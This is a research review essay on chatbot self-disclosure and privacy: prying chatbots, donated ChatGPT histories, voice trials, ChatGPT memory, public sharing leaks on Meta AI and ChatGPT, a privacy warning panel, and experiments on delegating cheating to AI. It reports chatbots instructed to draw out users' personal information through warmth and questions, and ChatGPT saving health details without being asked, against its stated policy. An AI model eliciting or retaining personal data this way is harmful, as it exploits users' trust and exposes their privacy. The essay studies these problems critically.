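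The models are also more than two years old and much weaker than current ones. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the large Llama model drew out more information than the two small models, with almost no change in how risky or trustworthy it seemed. This suggests a more capable model would draw out even more, unless its developer has also trained it to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between models, but GPT-4o wrote every reply, and only the planning behind the replies varied.

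The hardest problem is that the reciprocal chatbot worked mostly through ordinary warmth. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that agreeable, validating replies can work as "openers", just as some people's manner makes them easy to confide in. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* cites research in which people disclosed more to empathetic language-model chatbots than to factual ones. Oh and colleagues gave their chatbot its invented past to make it more supportive.

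Zhan and colleagues recommend warnings, which may protect users, and audits of custom chatbots by the platforms that host them. An audit could look for questions unrelated to the user's request, promises of confidentiality that the operator does not keep, and connections that send the conversation to someone else. These would be better signs than warmth, which many harmless products also show. Zhan and colleagues point out that automatic detection faces a similar difficulty, because a supportive conversation can look like an appropriate place to share something private.

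Their experiment also did not include a warm chatbot that had no instructions to ask for anything. Maya, the imaginary companion with the warm voice, might be such a chatbot. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of what people told the reciprocal chatbot they would also have told one that was just friendly.

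## Voice, companionship and personal data in real ChatGPT use

People also tell chatbots about themselves when nobody has instructed the chatbot to find out. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens outside experiments by collecting the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The histories held about 825,000 turns (a user message and ChatGPT's reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. Personal information was common, especially when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, which they did more often in voice conversations. But when other researchers randomly assigned people to speak or type, those who typed disclosed more.

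### Three hundred donated histories

Participants used their right under European Union law to get a copy of the data OpenAI held about them, then donated their conversations to the researchers for five dollars. They were recruited through Prolific, and each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They had presumably written most of their messages before they heard of the study, so they had no reason to perform for researchers. This is an advantage over laboratory chats, where participants know that somebody will read their answers.

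The donors were not typical of the public, though. About 61% were men, half lived in the United States, and all were regular users. People who donate their chats may also be unusually open. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) found that users of the chatbot platform Character.AI who reported more self-disclosure were more likely to donate their conversations. If the same is true of ChatGPT users, the 300 histories contain more personal information than average.

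GPT-4o labelled the conversations because there were too many to read. To find personal data, it was given only the users' messages and used the definitions in European law, which cover names and locations as well as health and religion. It also classified the role the user gave ChatGPT at each turn as an assistant that carries out instructions, an advisor that offers expertise, or a companion for social or empathetic conversation. It marked replies in which ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike. On 50 conversations that researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o was right about personal data 79% of the time and about the role 72% of the time, so small differences between groups are somewhat doubtful.

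### Companions and voice

The main results for personal data were as follows.

| Turns | Share in which the user gave personal data |
|---|---|
| All turns | 22% |
| User treated ChatGPT as a companion | Over 35% |
| User treated ChatGPT as an advisor or assistant | 18–20% |
| ChatGPT used humanlike language | 26% |
| ChatGPT did not use humanlike language | 20% |

Much of this disclosure was practical, since a covering letter, for example, is hard to write without knowing where the applicant has worked. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, about the same share as conversations about health and mental health.

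Companion turns made up 35.2% of turns in audio and 13.7% elsewhere. Karnam and colleagues suggest that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. They do not report how often people gave personal data in audio. As a rough estimate, if companion turns contained personal data 35% of the time and other turns 19% of the time, whether spoken or typed, the extra companion turns in audio would raise the overall rate from about 21% to about 25%. So even if speaking does lead people to use ChatGPT as a companion, that change alone would have a fairly small effect on disclosure.

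The share of ChatGPT's replies that GPT-4o labelled humanlike rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the data. Users' tendency to address ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. Over roughly the same period, the share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, and the share who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%.

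People may have told ChatGPT more because OpenAI made it more humanlike and they began to treat it as a friend, but several other explanations fit the records equally well.

### Why the records cannot show cause

Topic is the most obvious confounder. Role-play accounted for 43% of companion conversations and mental health for another 24%. Someone who wants to talk about a divorce will mention it and will probably also talk to ChatGPT as a companion, without either one causing the other. In role-play, GPT-4o may also have counted an invented character's name or illness as the user's own.

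The companion label is also partly circular. GPT-4o assigned the role by reading the conversation, so it could have assigned "companion" because the user described a painful week. The labelling method alone would then produce some link between companionship and personal data.

Each turn begins with the user's message and ends with ChatGPT's reply, so a disclosure can prompt humanlike language in the same turn. For example, a user might write that their mother is ill, and ChatGPT might answer "I'm so sorry you are going through this". This effect could account for some or all of the gap between 26% and 20%.

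The label is also broad. About two-thirds of the replies labelled humanlike contained claims to personhood, a category that includes saying "I". Expressions of inner states, such as "I am glad", appeared in 37% and attempts to build a relationship in only 9%. A reply that ends "I can also put this in a table" could count as humanlike, although few people would confide in a chatbot because of it. The doubling since mid-2024 may therefore reflect more offers of help as well as more warmth.

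Comparing periods doesn't solve these problems, because several things changed at once. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was a different model and added audio. People also used it for different things than GPT-3.5. The share of conversations about role-play nearly tripled, the share about health rose by a third and the share about programming fell by half. Participants were also gaining experience with ChatGPT. Even the rise in the proportion of participants who disclosed something is ambiguous, since people who send more messages have more chances to disclose at least once.

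Follow-up questions may better explain why people share personal data with ChatGPT. Karnam and colleagues looked for replies that ended by suggesting a next step or asking for more information. Users went along with at least one such suggestion or request in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in nearly 50% afterwards. Around 60% of the conversations in which they did so contained personal data, compared with around 40% of those in which they went along with none of ChatGPT's suggestions or requests.

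Here too the comparison is partly circular, because answering a personal question counts both as going along with ChatGPT and as disclosing. Longer conversations also give users more opportunities to do both. But Zhan and colleagues' experiment with prying chatbots gives independent reason to think that asking questions affects how much people disclose, and ordinary ChatGPT now asks many questions. OpenAI could test this by turning off follow-up questions for a random group of users and comparing how much they and other users disclose.

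### A trial that assigned the voice

The donated histories lack random assignment, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to study voice. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Standing instructions made the neutral voice more reserved and the engaging voice more expressive. The researchers also assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or whatever conversations they liked. The three modes and three conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people.

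People disclosed more about themselves in text than in voice, and their text conversations contained more emotional content. They disclosed more overall to the engaging voice than to the other voice, but they didn't disclose more about their feelings.

Neither social habits nor fear of judgement alone can explain both results. Social habits should have led people to disclose more by voice than by text, and fear of judgement should have led them to disclose more to the neutral voice than to the engaging one. A warm manner may encourage disclosure while speaking aloud discourages it. People may worry about being overheard, or find it easier to express something difficult when they can edit it first. The trial did not test these explanations.

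The paper's findings on emotional dependence changed between versions. In the first, Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the benefit was smaller among heavy users. They also reported slightly more loneliness but less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those free to choose. But the evidence for voice was mixed even then, because one analysis using the repeated measurements from the four weeks showed no significant effect.

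In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by the same team, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) say the benefit of voice appeared when they controlled for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because people chose how much to talk after the researchers had assigned them a mode. Comparing people with equal usage can therefore bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

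The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), drops the claim. It reports no significant effect of either mode or conversation type on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The conversations still differed between the groups, so speaking or typing seems to have changed what people said to ChatGPT without detectably changing how attached to it they were after a month. With about 109 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, and a month of short daily chats is weak evidence of what years of using a companion chatbot might do.

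People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. This is a correlation, and it may arise because lonely people talk to the chatbot more. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it.

### Choosing to speak

Phang and colleagues ran 25 automatic classifiers over OpenAI's records of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, looking for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and requests for support. Most of the classifiers detected these signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, the opposite of the trial's result on emotional content.

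The findings probably conflict because ordinary users choose when to speak. They might type when debugging code but talk when they want company on a walk home. Voice conversations would then be more emotional even if speaking had no effect on what people say. In the trial, researchers chose who used voice, so this difference disappeared. Users' choice of when to speak would also explain the high share of companion turns in the donated audio.

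A comparison in the OpenAI records between the two voice modes ChatGPT had at the time supports this. The older mode turned speech into text, passed it to a text model and read the answer aloud, while the newer one processed speech directly and replied in real time. The newer mode had slightly fewer emotional conversations, though it should have had more if a more natural voice were what made people emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people had not yet got used to the newer mode, which is possible, but the comparison shows no sign that a more lifelike conversation draws out more feeling.

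In both the trial and the records, a small group of users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even when a minority uses the product quite differently.

The trial also leaves out one way voice could increase disclosure. Its participants had agreed to talk to ChatGPT every day, so it compared conversations that were going to happen anyway. In a real product, a voice button may lead to conversations that users would not have typed, such as a long complaint about work during the drive home. A company that adds voice to a text-only companion could then learn more about its users overall even if they disclosed less per conversation. To measure this, researchers would have to give the button to a random half of users and count everything those users disclosed,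 in speech and in text.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about users and uses them in later chats. Until recently, it saved them as separate short entries that appeared in the files users could download, so researchers could compare what people had said with what ChatGPT saved.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) looked for personal health data in 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers analysed the conversations with a language model on their own computers because the material was so sensitive. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health data, but the definition was broad. The largest category was age, sex or occupation given as background to a health question, and the next largest was diet, exercise and sleep. The researchers also instructed the model to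 treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, which would count some questions about a sick child as disclosures about the parent. More serious disclosures, such as a stigmatised condition or the name of a clinic, appeared in 3.6% of conversations.

ChatGPT had saved 7,051 memory entries about 766 of these people. Zaman and Hoque searched the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages and found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of the entries. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 of the people whose histories Karnam and colleagues collected and found that they had asked for 84 of 2,050 entries, or 4%. Searches like these can miss a request such as "from now on, call me by my surname", but probably not often enough to change the finding.

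OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving did not in itself breach policy. But it also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user requested it. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. Their percentages imply roughly 90 entries about health, about as many as users had requested on all subjects combined. Requests could therefore explain all the health entries only if users had asked ChatGPT to remember almost nothing else.

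The evidence is less clear for Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory concentrates the most dangerous facts. They report health data in 41% of memory entries, about twice the rate in conversations. But the model that identified the health data also gave 82% of the entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data or only general questions. At least 1,600 entries must have received both labels, which contradict each other. Going by the risk scores, about 18% of memory entries contained personal health data, slightly less than the share of conversations. Serious disclosures appeared in 3.6% of both.

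Health information was milder in memory than in conversations. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but 4% of those in memory, where background facts such as age and occupation dominated.

The better argument for concern is that memory can keep details after they stop being true and combine them with others. A user who asks about a cough is describing one week, but a memory entry stating that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" has no end date. Memory also puts a person's age, job, town and diagnosis in one place, though the person may have mentioned them months apart. In Nissenbaum's terms, people gave the information to get an answer, and ChatGPT then used it to build a profile. Anyone who shares the account or breaks into it can read that profile.

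Users can judge this risk only if they know what ChatGPT has saved. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear. They report that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a "Memory Summary", which hides individual entries by default, although users can switch back to the older system. Zaman and Hoque propose a small notice beside each reply that names what ChatGPT has just saved and offers an undo button. Nobody has yet tested this notice on ChatGPT's users, but it might make people more careful about what they say next. The visible chat history had that effect on some participants who used Cox and colleagues' "Familiar" chatbot.

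## Share buttons, public feeds and privacy warnings

ChatGPT's memory keeps what users say within their own accounts, but a share button can make it public. In 2025, users of Meta AI and ChatGPT published conversations that many of them seem to have thought would stay private or reach only a friend. Neither company published chats by default, and users had to take more than one step to publish them. Researchers have also tested an interface that interrupts people before they send something sensitive. The results were encouraging, but the group was very small.

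### Meta AI's Discover feed

Meta launched its Meta AI app in April 2025 as an assistant that would get to know its users, remember what they said and talk with them aloud. The app's "Discover" feed showed people how others were using AI. In its launch statement, Meta (2025) promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it".

To post a conversation to Meta AI's public feed, a user tapped a "share" button at the top right of the screen and then a "post" button, a Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo. Some users seem to have thought that the first button saved the chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). The feed contained confessions, medical details and legal problems. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes one person asking how to improve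 their bowel movements and another asking whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. One man had added "keep this private" to his posts, apparently after realising they were public.

Reporters mostly inferred the misunderstanding from posts like these. The inference is reasonable, since few people would knowingly publish a relative's tax problem, but the reports give only examples and no total, so they don't show how common the mistake was. Some people may also have posted embarrassing questions as a joke. Meta's spokesperson did not respond when Gizmodo asked why so many users might have posted by mistake.

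Rachel Tobac, a security expert whom Engadget quoted, thinks the problem was that people's settled idea of a chatbot did not include a social media feed. The Mozilla Foundation, in *Meta* (2025), a petition that more than 10,000 people signed, complained that the app lacked the icons and other cues that normally indicate that a post is public.

In June, Meta added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone" and that users should avoid sharing personal or sensitive information. The warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. A spokesperson told Engadget that posting already took several steps, which were meant to create friction. But extra steps prevent a mistake only if they help people notice it, and someone who thinks "share" means "save" may tap through the next screen still believing that.

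In early July, the Mozilla Foundation wrote that Meta had also "briefly" made a warning screen mandatory, and asked Meta to make it permanent. A month later, Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, found two clearly worded options in the app. One posted the conversation to the public feed "so anyone can see it", and the other created a link for "specific people". Willison, a software developer, praised the wording but argued that with millions of users, some would still press the wrong button. He may be right, but the June accidents are poor evidence for this, because he took his screenshot in August and says Meta might have changed the text by then.

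Meta later went beyond rewording and restricted what people could post. By 2026, according to its help page, the feed accepted only AI-generated videos. Users can no longer post a written conversation about a medical problem there, though they can still publish a video they regret.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" box

ChatGPT users who shared a conversation saw a window headed "Public link created", which Willison reproduces. It contained a web address, a button to copy it and an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The explanation under the label, "Allows it to be shown in web searches", was in smaller, lighter text, according to a news report that David (2025) quoted on a mailing list in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*.

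Leaving a box unticked by default is normally the cautious design, because people who ignore it stay private. But some ChatGPT users ticked the box that made a chat "discoverable" without wanting it to appear on Google. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) gives a possible reason, taken from the magazine Fast Company, that they only wanted to forward the chat to friends or family. They may have thought that a friend could not open the link unless the box was ticked.

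Willison points out that to understand the checkbox, users had to know that "web searches" meant Google and its competitors, not a search box inside ChatGPT, and that a page can be open to anyone with its address without appearing in Google. He adds that hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a colleague also wants it in Google, so a sensible reader might conclude that the checkbox must mean something else.

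Reports of the scale differ widely, partly because they count different things. Fortune (2025) reported more than 4,500 conversations in Google's index. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that nearly 50,000 had disappeared from Google after Digital Digging's first article. A researcher collected nearly 100,000 indexed conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. That collection included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and people's relationship troubles, but also many requests for help with LinkedIn posts.

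Some users presumably wanted an audience, so none of these figures is a count of mistakes. The figures are also tiny beside the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, but that comparison makes the design look better than it should, because most of those people never opened the sharing window. Judging the checkbox would require knowing how many people saw it, how many ticked it and how many of those understood it.

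OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear". It then removed the option, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". OpenAI also worked with search engines to remove the indexed conversations, but copies remained elsewhere. Digital Digging found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

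Removing the box dealt with only one route to publication. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that in July 2026 Google users could find many shared conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, some reportedly containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic said that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links, but also that a shared conversation is public web content, which other services may archive. Nolan blames share features that create pages search engines can read by default, often without the user knowing, so a conversation can become public even when nobody has misread a label.

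### From telling to publishing

Telling a chatbot something gives the information to the company that runs it. Creating a share link exposes the conversation to anyone who obtains the link, and posting it to a feed or letting a search engine index it makes it public. In Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, this change of recipient matters even though the words stay the same. Someone can distrust a company, as the ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues did on average, without expecting an employer or a former partner to read the conversation.

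On a phone, "share" often means sending a photo to one person, but on Facebook it can mean showing the photo to hundreds. If a label leaves the audience unclear, people can assume the audience is the same as in the product they know best.

A default can also determine how much people publish. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, sharing from the top of a chat includes everything up to that point, while sharing from a single reply includes only that reply. If someone asks about a diagnosis, then gets a recipe for low-salt soup and shares it with the button at the top, the recipient can read about the diagnosis too. The desktop site shows a preview, which helps only if the user looks back through it.

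This makes the decision harder than the privacy calculus suggests. People weigh the risk when they type, and the chatbot may be the only reader they have in mind. The risk can grow days later, when they press a share button while thinking about something else. Sharing is also hard to reverse. OpenAI's links don't expire, and although users can delete them, a recipient who has already imported the conversation keeps a copy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes conversations from several companies' chatbots that anyone could read on the Internet Archive.

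### A panel that stops the message

People can also overlook sensitive details in a message, especially when they paste in a long document. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a way to catch such details before they leave the user's computer.

Researchers built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and connected it to GPT-4o. When someone tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth or US social security number, the interface held the message back and opened a panel beside it. The panel listed each detail and offered to remove it or replace it with a fake value. It could also reduce an address to its state and postcode, or a birth date to its year. Users could still send the message unchanged. Two other buttons led to ChatGPT's existing settings for memory and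 for opting out of model training on their chats.

Ten computer science students each took part in two sessions, first without the panel and then with it one to four days later. They sorted customer complaints, searched contracts, summarised emails and drafted messages. The researchers had planted sensitive details throughout the material and encouraged the students to treat it as real. They did not tell the students that the study was about privacy until it was over.

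| What students did | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced or removed details using one of the three methods | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Left out some details by hand before sending | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Used a privacy setting already in ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Of the eight who used the panel's replacements, three replaced everything it marked and five replaced only some of it. One student sent everything unchanged, and another barely used the chatbot in either session. The students who left out details by hand in the second session did so only after the panel had interrupted them at least once, so the panel seems to have affected what they noticed as well as what they clicked.

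Unlike many privacy studies, this one recorded what people actually sent, but the private details weren't their own. One student was more careful with details the task presented as hers than with other people's. Another shared the details presented as his because they concerned only him. Both students might have acted differently with their real social security numbers.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. Everyone used the panel second, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain part of the change. Nezhad and colleagues alternated two sets of tasks, which rules out more worrying material in one set as an explanation, but no group did both sessions without the panel. Still, none of the students used any of the three methods or looked for the privacy settings in the first session, and it seems unlikely that so many would have started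 a few days later without being prompted.

The settings were available in both sessions, behind the profile icon. Making them visible got half the students to use at least one. This fits the findings of *Hoovered up as a data point*, in which Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 British chatbot users and found that only 7% had opted out of model training. Many also wrongly believed that opting out or deleting their data would erase what a model had already learned.

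The wording of a setting also affected one student's choice. She said that she would opt out of training, but decided to stay in after reading ChatGPT's description of the option, which emphasises the benefits of staying in. Another student opted out and switched off memory, then stopped removing details from his messages because he trusted OpenAI's promise not to train on them. However, opting out of training does not stop the company from receiving those details.

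### A more playful sign-up

The panel interrupts people who are concentrating on a task. But an interface can also make a request for personal information so enjoyable that people think less about privacy. Jiaqi Agnes Bao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues at Penn State University tested this in *Are you fooled by interactivity?*, in which 216 people went through the sign-up process for a simulated fitness app.

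The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the app. Its messages either asked simple questions or built on the person's earlier answers, as a chatbot does. Each version also allowed no, some or a lot of interaction with the images on the screen, such as clicking and zooming. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how playful the app felt and how worried they were that someone could misuse their information.

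Both kinds of interactivity made people like the app more and want to keep using it. The researchers attribute this to a greater sense of playfulness and less concern about privacy. The connected messages made people less alert, although Sundar had expected the opposite because a conversation requires thought.

The experiment's reported outcomes were feelings and intentions, so it did not show that people gave away more, even though Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes users as "letting their guard down and risking their privacy". It is plausible that people who worry less disclose more, and Zhang and Zhu's chatbot experiment gives this some support. But a fitness app's sign-up form has roughly the same questions for everyone, and people may fill it in whether or not they are worried. To test whether less worried users disclose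 more, the researchers would have needed to include optional questions and count the answers.

It is also unclear whether reduced concern is always bad. In the earlier *Privacy concerns in mobile technology*, Jung, Bao and colleagues proposed the same kind of connected messaging as a solution, because privacy worries can put people off an app that would benefit their health. Whether the effect helps or harms people depends on how well the app handles their data, which they usually can't judge when signing up.

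Bao suggests interrupting a chatbot conversation with a pop-up that asks users to rate their experience, which might also make them pause and think about what they are sharing. She bases this on signs that combining the two sorts of interactivity can encourage reflection. However, the fitness-app experiment did not include such a pop-up in a chatbot conversation, and a request for a rating contains nothing about privacy. The pop-up could just as easily annoy people or lead them to write even more about themselves in the comment box.

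### Whether warnings are worth the interruption

One objection to warnings is that people ignore them. Willison argues that users treat any dialog as something to get past on the way to their goal, and a warning could become even less effective as users get used to it. The panel study can't rule this out because its students saw the panel in a single session of about an hour, when it was new and a researcher was recording their screens.

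Following a privacy warning can also make the chatbot less useful. If a user removes every name from a chain of emails, the chatbot may not be able to tell who agreed to what. The panel's fake-name option caused the same problem because it replaced every name with the same one, and three students avoided it for that reason. One also disliked having to put the real names back into the answer. Many of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed struggled to balance privacy against getting a useful response.

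A warning about a specific detail lets people decide whether the chatbot needs it. One student saw that a car lease contained dates of birth, reread the question and removed them because they were irrelevant. Another, checking a schedule for clashes, cut addresses down to the state and postcode because the chatbot might need to estimate travel times. A third kept the names in a set of emails because the summary would have made no sense without them. A general instruction to avoid sensitive information would not have helped them much with these decisions.

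This seems right, though incomplete, and it makes the student who sent everything a less clear case of failure. People can also understand a risk and accept it. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a design study of tools that estimate the privacy risk of an online post, participants imagined how a character would respond to the estimate. One wrote about a woman who posts about her former partner against the tool's advice because she badly wants to tell her side of the story. If she knew what she was risking, the warning did its job even though she posted.

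Some of the loss of usefulness is also avoidable. Nezhad and colleagues suggest that software could keep a temporary list of the real values and their substitutes, then put the real ones back into the chatbot's answer. The chatbot could also ask for less information. To judge whether some emails sound angry, for example, it could request only the text of the messages, without the senders' details.

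A more serious weakness is that people may treat whatever the software leaves unmarked as safe. The researchers deliberately made the panel ignore some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers, and included a note that its list might be incomplete. Four students noticed such details or realised there might be some, but did nothing about them. Only one looked for them. Detection would also be harder in real use, because the panel only had to recognise details its designers had planted.

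The panel would not have prevented most of the embarrassment on Meta's feed either. A question about bowel movements contains no name or phone number to mark, and it is sensible to ask a chatbot about them. The person asking needed to know who else would see the question. A warning for a share button should therefore name the audience and ideally show the most personal part of the conversation beside it, so that someone sharing a soup recipe sees that they are also sharing a diagnosis from the same conversation.

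## How the way of giving instructions changes what people ask an AI to do

An interface can change what people ask an AI system to do, as well as what they tell it. The most thorough evidence comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on cheating for money. The experiments gave people several ways to instruct a machine. About three in four people asked for honest work when they had to write exact rules, but about one in seven did when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

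### One die roll, four ways to report it

Most of the experiments used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it differently:

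- People who wrote rules stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- People who chose training examples picked one of three sets of reports for the program to learn from. One set was accurate, one was sometimes too high, and one reported a six every time.
- People who used the dial picked one of seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered rolls at random until they added up to the total for that setting.

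| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Written rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | The accurate set, out of three | About 50% |
| Dial | "Maximize accuracy", out of seven settings | About 15% |

Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but let those in the three delegation groups report the rolls themselves instead. Among those who delegated, the interface again changed what they asked the machine to do, and the percentages were almost the same as in Study 1. About half of each group delegated, whichever interface they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the training examples and the dial to attract more people than the written rules, because those two interfaces make cheating more comfortable.

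Self-selection can't be the main explanation for the pattern in Study 2. People who choose to delegate might be less honest to begin with, but the same pattern appeared in Study 1, where participants couldn't choose whether to delegate.

The dial's figure depends partly on how the researchers counted, since moving the dial a single notch from the honest setting counted as cheating. Someone choosing at random among the seven settings would have picked the honest one 14% of the time, very close to the observed 15%. Still, people clearly weren't choosing at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, compared with the one in six expected from random choice. Köbis and colleagues also got the same main results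 when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

### Profiting without stating the lie

Köbis and colleagues argue that people pass up profitable lies partly because they want to keep seeing themselves as honest. Writing the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money without doing so, and can tell themselves that the machine chose the method. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares turning the dial to asking somebody to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

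This explanation doesn't account for the results with written rules. In both studies, honesty fell from about 95% when people reported for themselves to 75% when they wrote rules. Köbis and colleagues had expected little difference, since a rule leaves nothing vague. Delegating seems to have made some people cheat even when they had to state the lie in full.

Rahwan thinks that delegating an act creates a psychological buffer in itself, much as sending a drone to shoplift might feel different from doing it in person. The explanation may also be more mundane, because people reporting for themselves had to lie about a 2 they had just seen, then do the same for the next roll, while people writing rules made their decisions before any rolls had happened. The experiments can't separate these explanations. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans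 and Machines* (2026) cites research in which delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour.

Vagueness might explain the fall from 75% to 15%. But writing six rules also differs from setting one dial in other ways, such as the effort it takes and the words on the screen. To show that vagueness matters, a study would have to keep the dial and change one thing at a time.

### The same dial with different labels

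In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) had 788 people use the seven-setting dial and paid them a penny for each point the program reported. For half of them, the ends of the dial were labeled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". For the other half, the labels were "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Half of the people in each group also saw a table that previewed what the program would report at any setting they tried.

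| Labels on the dial | Chose the honest setting | Chose the most dishonest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and profit | 11% | 31% |
| Honesty and cheating | 30% | 20% |

The preview made no detectable difference to the settings people chose, although those who had it tried an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 among those who didn't. The preview also helped people predict their earnings more accurately.

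People who could see the program turning low rolls into high ones asked for just as much cheating. This is strong evidence against one version of the deniability explanation, in which people ask for profit because they can avoid finding out what the machine will do. The evidence is still consistent with another version, in which people want to avoid *calling* the act dishonest. With the accuracy and profit labels, people thought choosing a high setting was more permissible, and they felt more honest afterwards.

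A simpler explanation is that people thought they had permission. The researchers built a setting called "maximize profit" and offered it to people who were there to earn money, so participants may have concluded that using it was part of the task. Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what is wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment. People reported little guilt with either pair of labels, which is what one would expect if they thought the setting was allowed, but also if they had deceived themselves. The word "cheating" may also have hinted at what the researchers disapproved of.

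Neither explanation works well for the 70% who saw the honesty and cheating labels and still chose less than full honesty. Someone who moves a dial towards "maximize cheating" can hardly deny asking for cheating or think that the label grants approval. Perhaps these people didn't think a few pence mattered.

With its original labels, the dial produced about as little honesty as it had in Köbis and colleagues' studies. The experiment therefore replicated the dial result, though not fully independently, because two of its five authors had also worked on those studies.

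### Instructions in ordinary language

People usually instruct today's AI systems in sentences, which can be as vague or exact as they like. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and also report die rolls themselves. The participants later said what they had wanted each agent to report.

About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with written rules and far below the 85% who cheated with the dial. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mainly because they read more of the instructions as hinting at a little cheating.

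Some people used the chance to be vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who told the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Others were blunt, such as a participant in a later study who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income".

The deniability explanation doesn't easily account for the low total, because Köbis and colleagues had listed ordinary language among the interfaces that allow vague requests. Being able to hint was apparently not enough to produce as much cheating as the dial did. One possible reason is that the dial was labeled "maximize profit", while the text box was empty. If so, giving people a respectable name for cheating is more dangerous than letting them be vague. This is still a guess, because participants in Study 3 also did the task themselves and watched videos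 of honest and dishonest reporting, either of which could have made them think harder about honesty.

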